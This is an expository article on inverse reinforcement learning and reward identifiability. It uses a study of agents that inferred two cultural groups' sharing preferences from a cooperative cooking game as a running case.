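The term $p(\mathcal{D} \mid r)$ is the probability of the recorded choices under the reward $r$, again calculated with a softmax rule. Suppose the designer considers step costs of 0.5 and 1 equally plausible, each paired with the $w$ that fits. They remain equally plausible after any number of recordings from the first layout, and the average prediction without the detour is 53%, with 40% and 65% both possible. If players in the second layout then share on 30 of 100 trips, the odds become about ten to one in favour of 0.5.

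The posterior can also guide data collection. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes choosing the starting state of the next demonstration to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. A designer applying the same idea to layouts would record the second kitchen instead of more rounds in the first.

The exact posterior can rarely be calculated. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes the original approach of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), which draws many sample rewards from the posterior and averages them. They showed that acting on this average minimises the expected loss of reward. Like Abbeel and Ng's result, this is a guarantee about performance only. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments.

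Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 choice rule differs slightly from the one above because it values each action as if the person will make no errors afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues objected with an example of three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then divide. The 2007 rule gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The soft Bellman equation adds $\ln 2$ to the value of the junction where the shared road divides, because two good routes lead from it, so each route gets a probability of one third. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question. If the two routes divide only to go round opposite sides of the same building, most drivers would probably treat them as one.

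### Letting a network learn the reward

A weighted sum can't represent every preference. Players might value sharing only when the partner's pot is exactly one onion short, and no fixed weights on "onions in the pot" and "onions given away" can express that.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that maps a state's features to its reward. The loop stays the same. For each state, the error is the group's visits minus the visits expected under the current policy, and backpropagation uses these errors to adjust the network's weights. This raises the reward for states that the group visits more often than the policy does, and for states with similar features.

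One test used a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The artificial demonstrations followed the best policy, but with 30% of its actions replaced by random ones. The network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, but the weighted-sum version did not. The network also did better on newly generated grids, where the agent had to replan using the learned reward.

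In another test, the network learned its own spatial features from the raw map and needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. A more flexible reward model also allows more rewards to fit the data. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward is unrestricted, the logarithm of the group's action probabilities fits perfectly. An agent that replans with that reward behaves exactly like the cloned policy, even when the dynamics change.

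### Why economists have the same equations

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation differently, using *dynamic discrete choice* models, which infer preferences from sequences of choices among a limited set of options. In John Rust's 1987 version, circumstances that the observer did not record, such as the partner looking especially desperate at that moment, add an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ to each action $a$. The person then takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$.

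If these extra rewards are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the type 1 extreme value distribution, then the probability that action $a$ is best is exactly the probability the softmax policy gives it, and the average value of the best action is exactly the logarithm of the sum in the equation for $V(s)$. Two options worth 3 are together worth 3.69 because the person can take whichever one has the larger extra reward.

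In the machine-learning version, the person has no unrecorded rewards but receives a bonus for randomness at each step, equal to $\sigma$ times the policy's entropy. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average of the unrecorded rewards in the economic version, so the two models predict the same choices. They doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add that transport researchers use the same recursion to model route choice, which they call *recursive logit*. They also warn that identical equations can warrant different predictions when conditions change. For example, a slower game should lower $\sigma$ if players are inconsistent because they are rushed, but may not change it if they are responding to things the recording missed.

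### What the method costs

Unlike supervised imitation, IRL needs planning, and the basic loop repeats that planning after every change to the reward. This can be demanding even in a small kitchen. A kitchen with two chefs has 4.8 million states if each chef can be on any of ten squares and hold any of four things, each of two pots has five possible conditions, a bridge is either empty or full, and the clock has 60 seconds. Each extra detail multiplies that number.

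Several shortcuts reduce the computation. A 1993 estimator by the economists Hotz and Miller first estimates the group's action probabilities, as supervised imitation does. It uses them to calculate the long-run count of each feature once, then tries different weights without planning again. Guided cost learning improves the policy only a little after each change to the reward, instead of fully solving for the best policy each time.

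The loop also needs the dynamics, either as explicit probabilities or as a simulator. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that IRL research commonly assumes access to the dynamics, and that without it the learned policy is limited to what the data cover. Some newer methods infer rewards directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust caution that these methods still assume people correctly anticipate the results of their actions. They also point out that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires a model of those dynamics. For example, a designer who wants to know how the group would play after the bridge moves has to give the planner a model of the new kitchen.

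Finally, someone has to choose the features, or at least the inputs from which a network can build them. If the one-step model had no feature for steps, IRL would infer a value of −1.39 for sharing itself and predict 20% sharing after the detour disappeared, as the cloned policy does. Leaving out a feature can also make the inferred reward misleading. Tran and colleagues give the example of a model that infers a preference for staying at home when the real reason is childcare. Such a model might fit a city's travel records well but wrongly predict what would happen if a nursery opened nearby.

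## What happened when reward inference was tried on two cultural groups?

Oliveira and colleagues applied deep maximum-entropy IRL to people playing the two-chef kitchen game. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a cultural group's tendency to help by observing its members, and apply it in situations the members never faced. The inferred rewards ranked the two groups in the same order as their human play, both in the original kitchen and in every new setting. But nobody collected human play in the new settings, so the study can't show whether the agents' behaviour there was right.

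### How the two groups played

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more. Most participants received $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they delivered.

Each person played three rounds. In Rounds 1 and 3 they controlled the left-hand chef, who had a short walk to the onions. In Round 2 they controlled the right-hand chef, who had a long walk. A bot always controlled the other chef, though participants did not know this. In Rounds 1 and 3, the bot called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and never shared with the rest.

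In Round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in this round (P < 0.001). Even then, it was only about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

Participants who received help in Round 2 roughly doubled their sharing between Round 1 and Round 3, while those who received none shared about as much as before. The effect of one minute of being helped was therefore at least as large as the difference between the groups. A reward inferred from Round 1 can't predict this change unless its inputs include past help, and the inputs in this study did not. A policy cloned from Round 1 with the same inputs would also fail to predict it.

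The groups also differed in gender balance. About 52% of the Latino participants were women, compared with 78% of the White participants. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10% more than women in Round 1, an effect they describe as twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. They found that Latino participants still shared significantly more in an analysis that controlled for age, gender and political orientation, but they describe no such adjustment to the agents' training data. If "10%" means 0.1 onions per soup, the gender imbalance would account for about a quarter of the gap the agents learned from.

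### From onion deliveries to a reward function

The researchers trained the agents on Round 1 only. They cut the play into short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. This produced 2,958 traces, 476 of which (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers then removed every state in which the participant did not move, so the agents could not learn how long people hesitated.

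They built four training sets from these traces: one for each cultural group, one with only the traces that ended at the bridge, and one with only those that ended at the pot. The last two gave them a fully altruistic and a non-altruistic agent for comparison.

The study does not report what fraction of each group's traces ended at the bridge, which is the figure a cloned policy would be trained to match. That fraction can't be worked out from the averages per soup either. Across all participants, the traces contain 0.58 shared onions for every three that went into a pot, well above either group's average per delivered soup. This may be because some participants gave away many onions but delivered no soup, so they had no ratio to include in the average.

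The input to the reward function was a list of 18 numbers describing the state of the kitchen:

| Feature | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| Chef's place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
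| Whether the chef has an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other chef has an onion | 1 |

The researchers chose these by judgement and adjusted them based on training results. The list omits the time remaining and whether the other chef is calling for help. If participants valued answering a call more than giving an onion unasked, this reward function could not represent that preference.

A small neural network with 200 hidden units turned the 18 numbers into one reward. The researchers trained it following the loop from Wulfmeier and colleagues. Each time the reward changed, they found a policy for it using proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy through trial and error.

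Oliveira and colleagues say they judged each reward function by how much the states its policy visited differed from those in the human data. They do not report how large the difference was, so it is hard to know how faithfully either agent reproduced its group, even in the original kitchen.

### What the Sharing Ratio measures

The main results use a measure called the *Sharing Ratio*. It compares the average reward along a path that ends with sharing an onion to the average reward along a path that ends with cooking it:

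$$SR = \frac{ART(\tau_{\text{share}})}{ART(\tau_{\text{cook}})}, \qquad ART(\tau) = \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{n_\tau} \text{norm}\big(r(t)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a path of $n_\tau$ steps, $r(t)$ is the learned reward at step $t$, and "norm" rescales the rewards to the range 0 to 1. The paths came from the participants' traces. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the non-altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because some rewarded features, such as carrying an onion, occur on both kinds of path.

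The Sharing Ratio is calculated from the reward function, not from the agent's choices. Suppose every step while carrying an onion earns 0.4, except that the final step of a five-step cooking path earns 1. The cooking path then averages 0.52 per step. Suppose also that a sharing path takes four steps, and its final step earns 0.7 under one group's reward and 0.5 under the other's. Dividing the sharing path's average by the cooking path's gives Sharing Ratios of 0.91 and 0.82. An agent that always took the path with the higher average would cook every onion under either reward, so the two groups' agents would behave identically despite their different ratios. Noisily rational agents would sometimes share, but how often would depend on how inconsistent they are, which the ratio doesn't measure.

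*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, reports what Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and co-author of the study, said about the trained agents. He said that they played the participants' game and that those trained on the Latino and altruistic data were more generous. The university, the University of Washington, also announced that the Latino-trained agent gave away more onions than the White-trained agent. That may well be true, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many onions each agent gave away. The supplement has one example of each agent's play, in which the Latino-trained agent shares an onion and the White-trained agent cooks one.

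A count of onions given away per soup would have been easy to compare with the human figures. To match their groups, the Latino-trained agent would have had to give away 0.24 onions per soup and the White-trained agent 0.14. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would have put the two groups in the right order but been far too high.

### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues then moved the onion store, the counters and the chef's position to create six new layouts. In three, as in the original kitchen, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it. In two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. The researchers call success in these layouts *first-order generalisation*, meaning that a reward learned in one version of a task guides behaviour in another version without further training.

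The Latino-trained agent had the higher Sharing Ratio in all six layouts. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the three layouts where sharing took the shorter trip, so the measure reflected the effort involved.

These results also describe reward along paths. In the worked example, doubling the sharing path to eight steps lowers the two ratios from 0.91 and 0.82 to 0.84 and 0.79. The order would stay the same at any distance, because one group's reward is higher at the moment of sharing and equal everywhere else. The real reward functions depend on the chef's position, so moving the furniture could have changed the order. It didn't, which is mildly reassuring, but all six layouts reuse the same two reward functions, so they are far from six independent confirmations.

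The larger gap is in the human data, because no participant played in any of the new layouts. People might share much less when the bridge is far away, or they might feel more obliged to help when the other chef is visibly worse off. The two groups might also respond to distance differently. Testing transfer would require measuring both groups' sharing rates in at least some of the new layouts and comparing the agents' rates with theirs.

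### Keep or donate

For a harder test, the researchers gave the agents a different task, which they call *second-order generalisation*. The agent has some money and must decide at each step whether to keep it all or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The rules are:

- The AI agent starts with 5 units and the other agent with 2.
- At each of 100 steps, each of them has an expense of 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2.
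- Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the other agent receives 2.

On average, the AI agent earns about 1.25 units per step and has expenses of 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The other agent's income covers only about a fifth of its expenses. Without donations it would usually be broke, and the AI agent can't afford to support it fully.

The kitchen reward does not apply directly here, because there are no onions. The researchers therefore matched features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the values that IRL had assigned to these features in the kitchen and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. If $X$ is the AI agent's balance and $Y$ is the other agent's, the reward at each step amounts to

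$$r = \mathbf{1}[X>0] + w\,\mathbf{1}[Y>0] - \mathbf{1}[X=0].$$

Each bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the weight $w$ is the value of the other agent having any money. It was 0 for the non-altruistic agent, 0.08 for the White-trained agent, 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 1 for the fully altruistic agent. Every agent had a weight of 1 on its own money.

To see how $w$ affects a donation, suppose the other agent has nothing and one unit would keep it solvent for one step. Donating then gains $w$. The cost is that the AI agent may run out of money before its next salary. Each extra step without money costs it 2, because it loses the reward of 1 and pays the penalty of 1. If $p$ is the probability that the donation causes one such step, and later rewards count in full, donating is worthwhile when

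$$w > 2p.$$

| Agent | $w$ | Donates if the risk of an extra step without money is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-altruistic | 0 | Never gains by donating |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% |

Any donation that is worthwhile for the White-trained agent is therefore also worthwhile for the Latino-trained agent. The same order holds when we consider whole policies instead of single donations. Let $A$ be the expected total of a policy's rewards and penalties from the agent's own balance, and let $B$ be the expected number of steps for which the other agent has money. The policy is then worth $A + wB$. If policy 1 is the best for $w = 0.08$ and policy 2 is the best for $w = 0.27$, then

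$$A_1 + 0.08B_1 \ge A_2 + 0.08B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 + 0.27B_2 \ge A_1 + 0.27B_1.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $0.19(B_2 - B_1) \ge 0$. The agent with the larger weight keeps the other agent solvent for at least as long, which it can do only by donating.

The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from repeated trials, to compute the policies over 100,000 simulated episodes. As the weights imply, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both donated more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. The result held when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the probabilities of the two expenses. The inequality above does not depend on those settings, so these checks mainly confirm that Q-learning found sensible policies.

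The experiment shows that a designer can use a number inferred in one task in another task and get a policy that behaves sensibly there. It doesn't show that Latino participants would donate more than White participants, or that either group would donate at the rate its agent did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the donation game with people. They say that if the results disagreed with the agents' predictions, the AI would be "culturally misaligned".

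Another problem is that the kitchen reward could have been carried over to the donation task in other ways. IRL also assigned a higher value to "onion on bridge" for the Latino group than for the White group. That feature is closer to *having given something* than to the other chef having something. The two often occur together in the kitchen, so the data may do little to separate them, but they predict different behaviour in the donation task. Someone who values giving for its own sake would keep donating after the other agent had enough, while someone who values the other's solvency would stop. The researchers chose between these motives themselves when they carried over "other agent has onion" and left out "onion on bridge". They note that handmade features can introduce bias, and want future agents to learn features that apply across many tasks.

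People might also share differently if real money were at stake. Points in the kitchen were worth nothing outside the game, so sharing an onion only lowered a participant's score. The researchers say this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. If so, the weights of 0.08 and 0.27 come from a setting where generosity required unusually little sacrifice, and the agents then applied them to a scarce resource.

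### The comparison with imitation that nobody ran

Oliveira and colleagues contrast their method with supervised learning that mimics each group's play. They accept that mimicry would also produce one agent per group that reflects the group's average behaviour, similar to their own result in the original kitchen. But they claim that IRL has an advantage because its reward function can apply to new situations with the same features, and perhaps to new tasks where those features recur in a more abstract form.

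This argument is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it. Neither the paper nor the supplement includes a trained imitation agent. The altruistic and non-altruistic comparison agents also learned through IRL.

In the new kitchens, a cloned policy might have done better than the contrast suggests. It could have used the same 18 numbers, most of which describe where the chef is relative to the store, the bridge and the stove. A policy that learned "when carrying an onion near the bridge, put it down there 16% of the time" could still work after the furniture moved. It would probably fail where a new counter blocked the way, because it has no planner to find another route. A fairly small experiment could show whether it would reproduce people's sharing better or worse than the IRL agent, using traces the researchers have already collected and new human play in two or three of the layouts.

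A cloned kitchen policy has no "donate" action, so a designer would have to translate it by hand for the donation task, as was done for the IRL agent. The designer could do this just as crudely, by making the agent donate at each step with the probability that the group shared an onion. If the Latino traces ended at the bridge more often than the White ones, as the averages per soup suggest, this rule would also make the Latino agent donate more. So the main result, that the Latino agent donated more than the White one, doesn't show whether reward inference was needed or copying a rate would have been enough.

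The two agents would differ in when they donate. The crude rule donates at the copied rate whatever the two balances are, whereas the IRL agent gives when it has enough to spare and the other agent needs it. That pattern comes from planning with the reward, and it is the more interesting prediction to test on people. If people also gave mostly in those circumstances, the inferred reward would help explain when they give, which the copied rate does not.

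### Can people check what the agent values?

The researchers also claim that their reward function is easier to inspect than a large neural network. A designer can look at the value the agent places on the other chef having an onion, compare it across groups, and check it again as the agent keeps learning or after something goes wrong. The researchers say this could make AI safer if the method scales up.

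The evidence is a chart of the values each group places on three features. Both groups place a high value on onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The Latino group values an onion on the bridge, and the other chef having an onion, more than the White group does. These values match how the groups played, and a designer could change one to see how the agent would respond. A cloned policy is harder to inspect or adjust this way, because its preference for sharing is spread across its action probabilities in many states.

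However, the three values are harder to interpret than they appear. The reward comes from a network with 200 hidden units, in which the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. For example, an onion on the bridge might be worth a lot when the chef's own pot is full and almost nothing when it is empty. Oliveira and colleagues do not explain how they reduced this to one value per feature. Other reward functions can also fit the same play, so one that places a high value on helping is only one possible account of the group's motives.

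The claim also partly conflicts with the plan to improve the method. The 18 features are easy to interpret because people chose them for one kitchen. The researchers would like agents to learn their own features, so that people don't have to match onions to money by hand, but they recognise that learned features may be hard to interpret.

An agent that reproduces a group's behaviour faithfully also learns the group's faults, which makes inspection more important. Oliveira and colleagues warn that it could pick up stereotypes and discrimination if these are common among the people it observes, and they propose filters on both what it learns from and what it does. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) reports the researchers' view that such systems should also recognise context and stay flexible instead of categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes.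 The two agents in this study had little means of doing so because each had one reward function for its whole group, although members of the same group varied far more than the two group averages differed.

### One sentence that changed how people gave

Joseph reports that Meltzoff regards the study only as an initial proof of concept. Rajesh Rao, its senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with more data, and more varied data, from each culture. Variety probably matters more than amount. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment in which people from one culture gave differently after hearing one extra sentence.

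Cronk (2007, *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*) ran 50 games with Maasai men in Kenya. In each game, two players, anonymous to each other, each received 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give any part of this to the second, and the experimenter tripled the gift. The second could then return any part of what he had. In half the games, the instructions included the sentence "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* is a Maasai relationship in which people ask for what they need and their partners, if they can, give that amount and no more.

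The payoffs were identical, yet players transferred 28.2% of what they had in the osotua games and 35.3% in the games without the extra sentence. In the osotua games, first players also expected less in return. Those who gave more expected a larger share back in the other games, as an investor would, but not in the osotua games, where smaller gifts drew larger returns.

Suppose a designer fitted a reward function to players' choices in these games, equal to the player's own money plus $w$ times the other player's money. The osotua games would probably yield a smaller $w$, and the designer might conclude that the sentence made people less generous. Cronk argues that it would be wrong to read the lower transfers even as a loss of trust. He thinks players had moved from treating transfers as investments towards feeling obliged to meet genuine need, and a stranger who already has a day's wage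 may not need much.

The two interpretations lead to opposite predictions for the keep-or-donate task, where the other agent is usually close to running out of money. Osotua exists for that situation. If someone introduced the task as osotua, an agent with the smaller $w$ would donate less, but men who followed the rule Cronk describes might well donate more. To predict this correctly, a reward function would need features for the other person's need and for the kind of relationship the players think they are in, and its training data would need to include games in which both varied.

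## When does an inferred reward predict behaviour in a changed environment?

Oliveira and colleagues moved the furniture in their kitchen and let each agent replan with the reward it had learned in the original layout. This method can predict the wrong behaviour even if people choose exactly as the model assumes and the designer has unlimited recordings because, as with the unknown penalty for a step, rewards that fit one layout equally well can predict different behaviour in another.

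### Two motives and a broken bridge

Suppose a chef with an onion can keep it, which is worth 0, or put it on the bridge, where the other chef will pick it up. Under reward A, the act of sharing is worth −1, but it leads to an outcome worth 2 because the chef wants the partner to have the onion. Under reward B, the chef enjoys giving, which is worth 1, and doesn't care what happens to the onion afterwards. Ignoring discounting, sharing is worth a total of 1 under both rewards, so a noisily rational chef shares 73% of the time in either case.

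Now the bridge breaks. Players can still put onions on it, but they know that the onions will fall through. Sharing is now worth −1 under A, which predicts that players share 27% of the time. It is still worth 1 under B, which still predicts 73%.

A and B are only two of the possibilities. Let the outcome be worth $x$ and the act itself $1-x$, and let $q$ be the probability that the onion gets across. Sharing is then worth

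$$(1-x) + qx = 1-(1-q)x.$$

However many recordings we have of agents with a working bridge, we cannot infer $x$ from them, because $q=1$ and $x$ drops out. When the bridge is broken, sharing is worth $1-x$, so the prediction can be anything between 0% and 100%, depending on the $x$ we choose.

### Potential shaping

The general form of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

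$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The new reward adds the expected potential of the next state to the reward for each action, then subtracts that state's potential once the agent reaches it. Over a whole run these terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect. The new reward therefore ranks all policies as the old one did. In the kitchen, a potential $\Phi$ of 2 when the partner has the onion and 0 otherwise turns A into B. The reward for the act rises from −1 to 1, and the reward for the outcome falls from 2 to 0.

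Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. Apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, no other change guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. They were studying training, where extra rewards for partial progress can help a machine learn much faster, but are useful only if they don't change what it ends up doing.

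*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) explains that, for noisily rational people and a given $\sigma$ and $\beta$, two rewards produce the same action probabilities in an environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Shaping is therefore the only source of ambiguity when $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are fixed, and changing them would add more.

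With $X$ states and $A$ actions, a reward function contains $AX$ numbers. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out that behaviour supplies only $(A-1)X$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That is one number per state too few, so in the small kitchen with 4.8 million states and six actions, even perfect knowledge of the group's policy would leave 4.8 million numbers undetermined.

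The ambiguity matters when the environment changes because the shaping formula contains the dynamics $p$. Reward B gives 1 for sharing because sharing used to lead to an outcome worth 2 under A. Once the bridge breaks, B still gives 1 for sharing, although sharing no longer leads to that outcome.

### A perfect fit that returns the cloned policy

One member of this family makes IRL pointless. It is the logarithm of the group's own action probabilities, which always fits the recordings perfectly:

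$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

To see why replanning with it gives back the cloned policy, take $\sigma = 1$ and suppose that $V$ is zero in every state. The soft Bellman equation then gives

$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\times 0 = \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \log 1 = 0.$$

The supposition was therefore correct, and the equation has no other solution. Because the dynamics only multiply zeros, the result is the same in any environment. The planner chooses each action with probability $\exp(\log\pi(a\mid s)) = \pi(a\mid s)$, which is the cloned policy.

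In the bridge example, the log-policy reward is −0.31 for sharing and −1.31 for keeping. The difference is 1, as under B, so the prediction after the bridge breaks is again 73%. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-policy reward is the group's true reward, shaped with $\Phi(s)$ equal to $V(s)$. Each action's reward already includes the value of everything that followed it in the original environment, so planning does not change the predicted behaviour.

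IRL can outperform cloning under new dynamics only with an assumption about the reward or evidence beyond the recordings from one environment. A good fit to those recordings and the ability to replan are not enough.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A designer with no further information still has to pick a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose one. Some use whichever fitting reward the algorithm finds, which works well only if that reward is close to the true one. Lazzati and Metelli put Ziebart's and Wulfmeier's methods in this class, and Oliveira and colleagues used Wulfmeier's. Other methods guard against the worst reward that fits, which can make the resulting policy too cautious. A third class minimises the average loss over all the rewards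 that fit.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average reward, or *centroid*, because the policy that is best for it also has the smallest average loss, however the rewards are weighted. The weighting is harder to choose. They prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before anyone has seen any data. They instead limit the values that a reward produces, which treats all the relevant policies equally.

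For noisily rational demonstrators, the centroid is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to rescaling. This is because every reward that fits is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term, and the weighting treats each potential and its negative equally, so the shaping terms average to zero. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, the centroid in each state they visited is 1 for the action they took and 0 for the others.

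Their planner maximises the centroid exactly instead of choosing noisily, so it doesn't return the cloned policy. The log-policy reward is close to zero where the demonstrator was predictable and strongly negative for rare actions, so the agent heads for states where it can repeat the demonstrator's usual actions. Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this on a ten-by-ten grid by reversing the direction of each move, so that choosing left moved the agent right. They compared the centroid policy with one that matched, as closely as the new grid allowed, how often the demonstrator had taken each action in each state. The two behaved similarly. Both favoured the demonstrated actions, but the centroid policy weighted every visited state equally, while the matching policy gave more weight to states the demonstrator had visited often.

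This comparison did not include a plain cloned policy, but the similarity fits the algebra. If the arrow keys are reversed while a person is walking towards a goal, the person will soon press the opposite arrow. An agent that averages over every possible motive has no basis for making that switch, because it has not inferred that the person was walking towards a goal. Averaging limits the expected loss, but it is close to predicting that people will keep doing what they did before.

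### Assumptions that narrow the choice

A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, and Fu, Luo and Levine built their adversarial IRL method around it. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Fu and colleagues had considered the log-policy reward, found it could fail in new environments, and added assumptions to get a reward that transfers better.

The assumption helps because most shaping terms depend on the action. If two state-only rewards both fit the data, the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. Suppose a chef can stand still or step to a neighbouring square, and moves always succeed. The potential must then be the same on both squares. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring squares, so the potential is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

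In the bridge example, a state-only reward can't assign value to the act of sharing, so $x$ must be 1. This reward, C, predicts 50% sharing after the bridge breaks, which is wrong if the group's true reward is A or B. Oliveira and colleagues also used a state-only reward, whose inputs were 18 numbers describing the state. Their network could represent the effort of a walk, or any pleasure in giving, only as the value of being in particular states.

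Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing either this reward or the average reward over several actions determines the whole reward function. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that any other set of restrictions that determines the reward is equivalent to fixing the reward of one reference action in every state.

Fixing a reward at zero can add an assumption about what players want, even when it looks like a harmless choice of baseline. Suppose a designer assumes that doing nothing is worth zero in every state, including the one where the partner has just received the onion. This makes $x$ zero and selects reward B, so the designer has assumed that players don't care whether the partner gets the onion.

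Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe how an inferred reward can give wrong predictions in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers seldom have data on fixed costs, entry costs and what a firm can recover when it leaves, so they often set one of these to zero. If they set fixed costs to zero when the true costs are positive, the estimated profits come out too high. The estimated entry costs must then also be too high to explain why more firms don't enter. The resulting model fits the recorded choices as well as the true model does, but it overestimates how many firms will enter and leave when researchers simulate a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs.

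Measuring the missing reward is safer than assuming it. Van der Laan and colleagues mention using a separate dataset that records the rewards for some reference behaviour. In the kitchen, a designer might pay people for soups and measure how much money they would give up to get one onion to the other chef.

Even when the assumption that fixes the reward is correct, the reward still has to be estimated. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how estimation errors pass from the old environment to the new one. If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, a small error in solving the old environment's equations causes an error of about the same order in the new values. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels this effect to first order, so an error of 1% of some natural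 scale shrinks to nearer 0.01%. Other errors remain, and the guarantee requires the old recordings to cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment. The results in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

### Predictions that don't depend on the missing reward

Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Economists call a prediction *identified* if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. The bridge example contains both kinds of prediction:

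| Change to the kitchen | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A fee of 1 unit for each onion shared | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The bridge breaks | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| The reward or cost of the act halves | 82% | 62% | 73% |

The fee lowers the value of sharing from 1 to 0 under every reward in the family, so all of them, even the log-policy reward, correctly predict 50%. A policy cloned from rounds without a fee would still predict 73%. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that all rewards in the family give the same prediction whenever the change adds or subtracts amounts that the designer can state in advance and the dynamics stay the same.

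The designer has to state the fee in units of reward, though. To convert a fee of one game point into reward, the designer needs to know how much players care about a point, and the recordings may not show this. The designer can estimate it if the number of points for a soup has varied in the past, but otherwise has to make an assumption here too.

Removing an action also gives an identified prediction, as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before. Suppose the organisers cover the bridge so that nobody can put anything on it. All the rewards that fit the observed behaviour give the same prediction of what players will do instead. If the organisers leave the bridge open but broken, so that onions fall through, those rewards give different predictions. A designer who only counts delivered onions would see no difference between the two kitchens, but only the second prediction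 requires knowing why people shared.

Changes to the dynamics are the difficult case. Let $F_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $J$ be a reference action with unknown rewards $r_J$. Kalouptsidi and colleagues write what the recordings establish about the rewards of the other actions as

$$r_a = M_a\, r_J + b_a, \qquad M_a = (I-\beta F_a)(I-\beta F_J)^{-1},$$

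where $I$ is the identity matrix and $b_a$ comes from the observed choices and dynamics. If only the dynamics change, the prediction is identified exactly when $M_a$ stays the same for every action. The unknown rewards then cancel in the new environment as they did in the old one. A designer can check this without knowing any rewards, but few interesting changes pass. Breaking the bridge fails because the value of the outcome no longer cancels.

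The condition is less strict for parts of the environment that people can't affect, such as the weather or market prices. If the model correctly specifies how these enter the reward, and they have varied enough in the data, the data determine a single prediction of how people would respond to a change in their pattern. A transport planner might therefore be able to use recordings of travellers to predict how they would respond to more frequent rain, but not to a new road.

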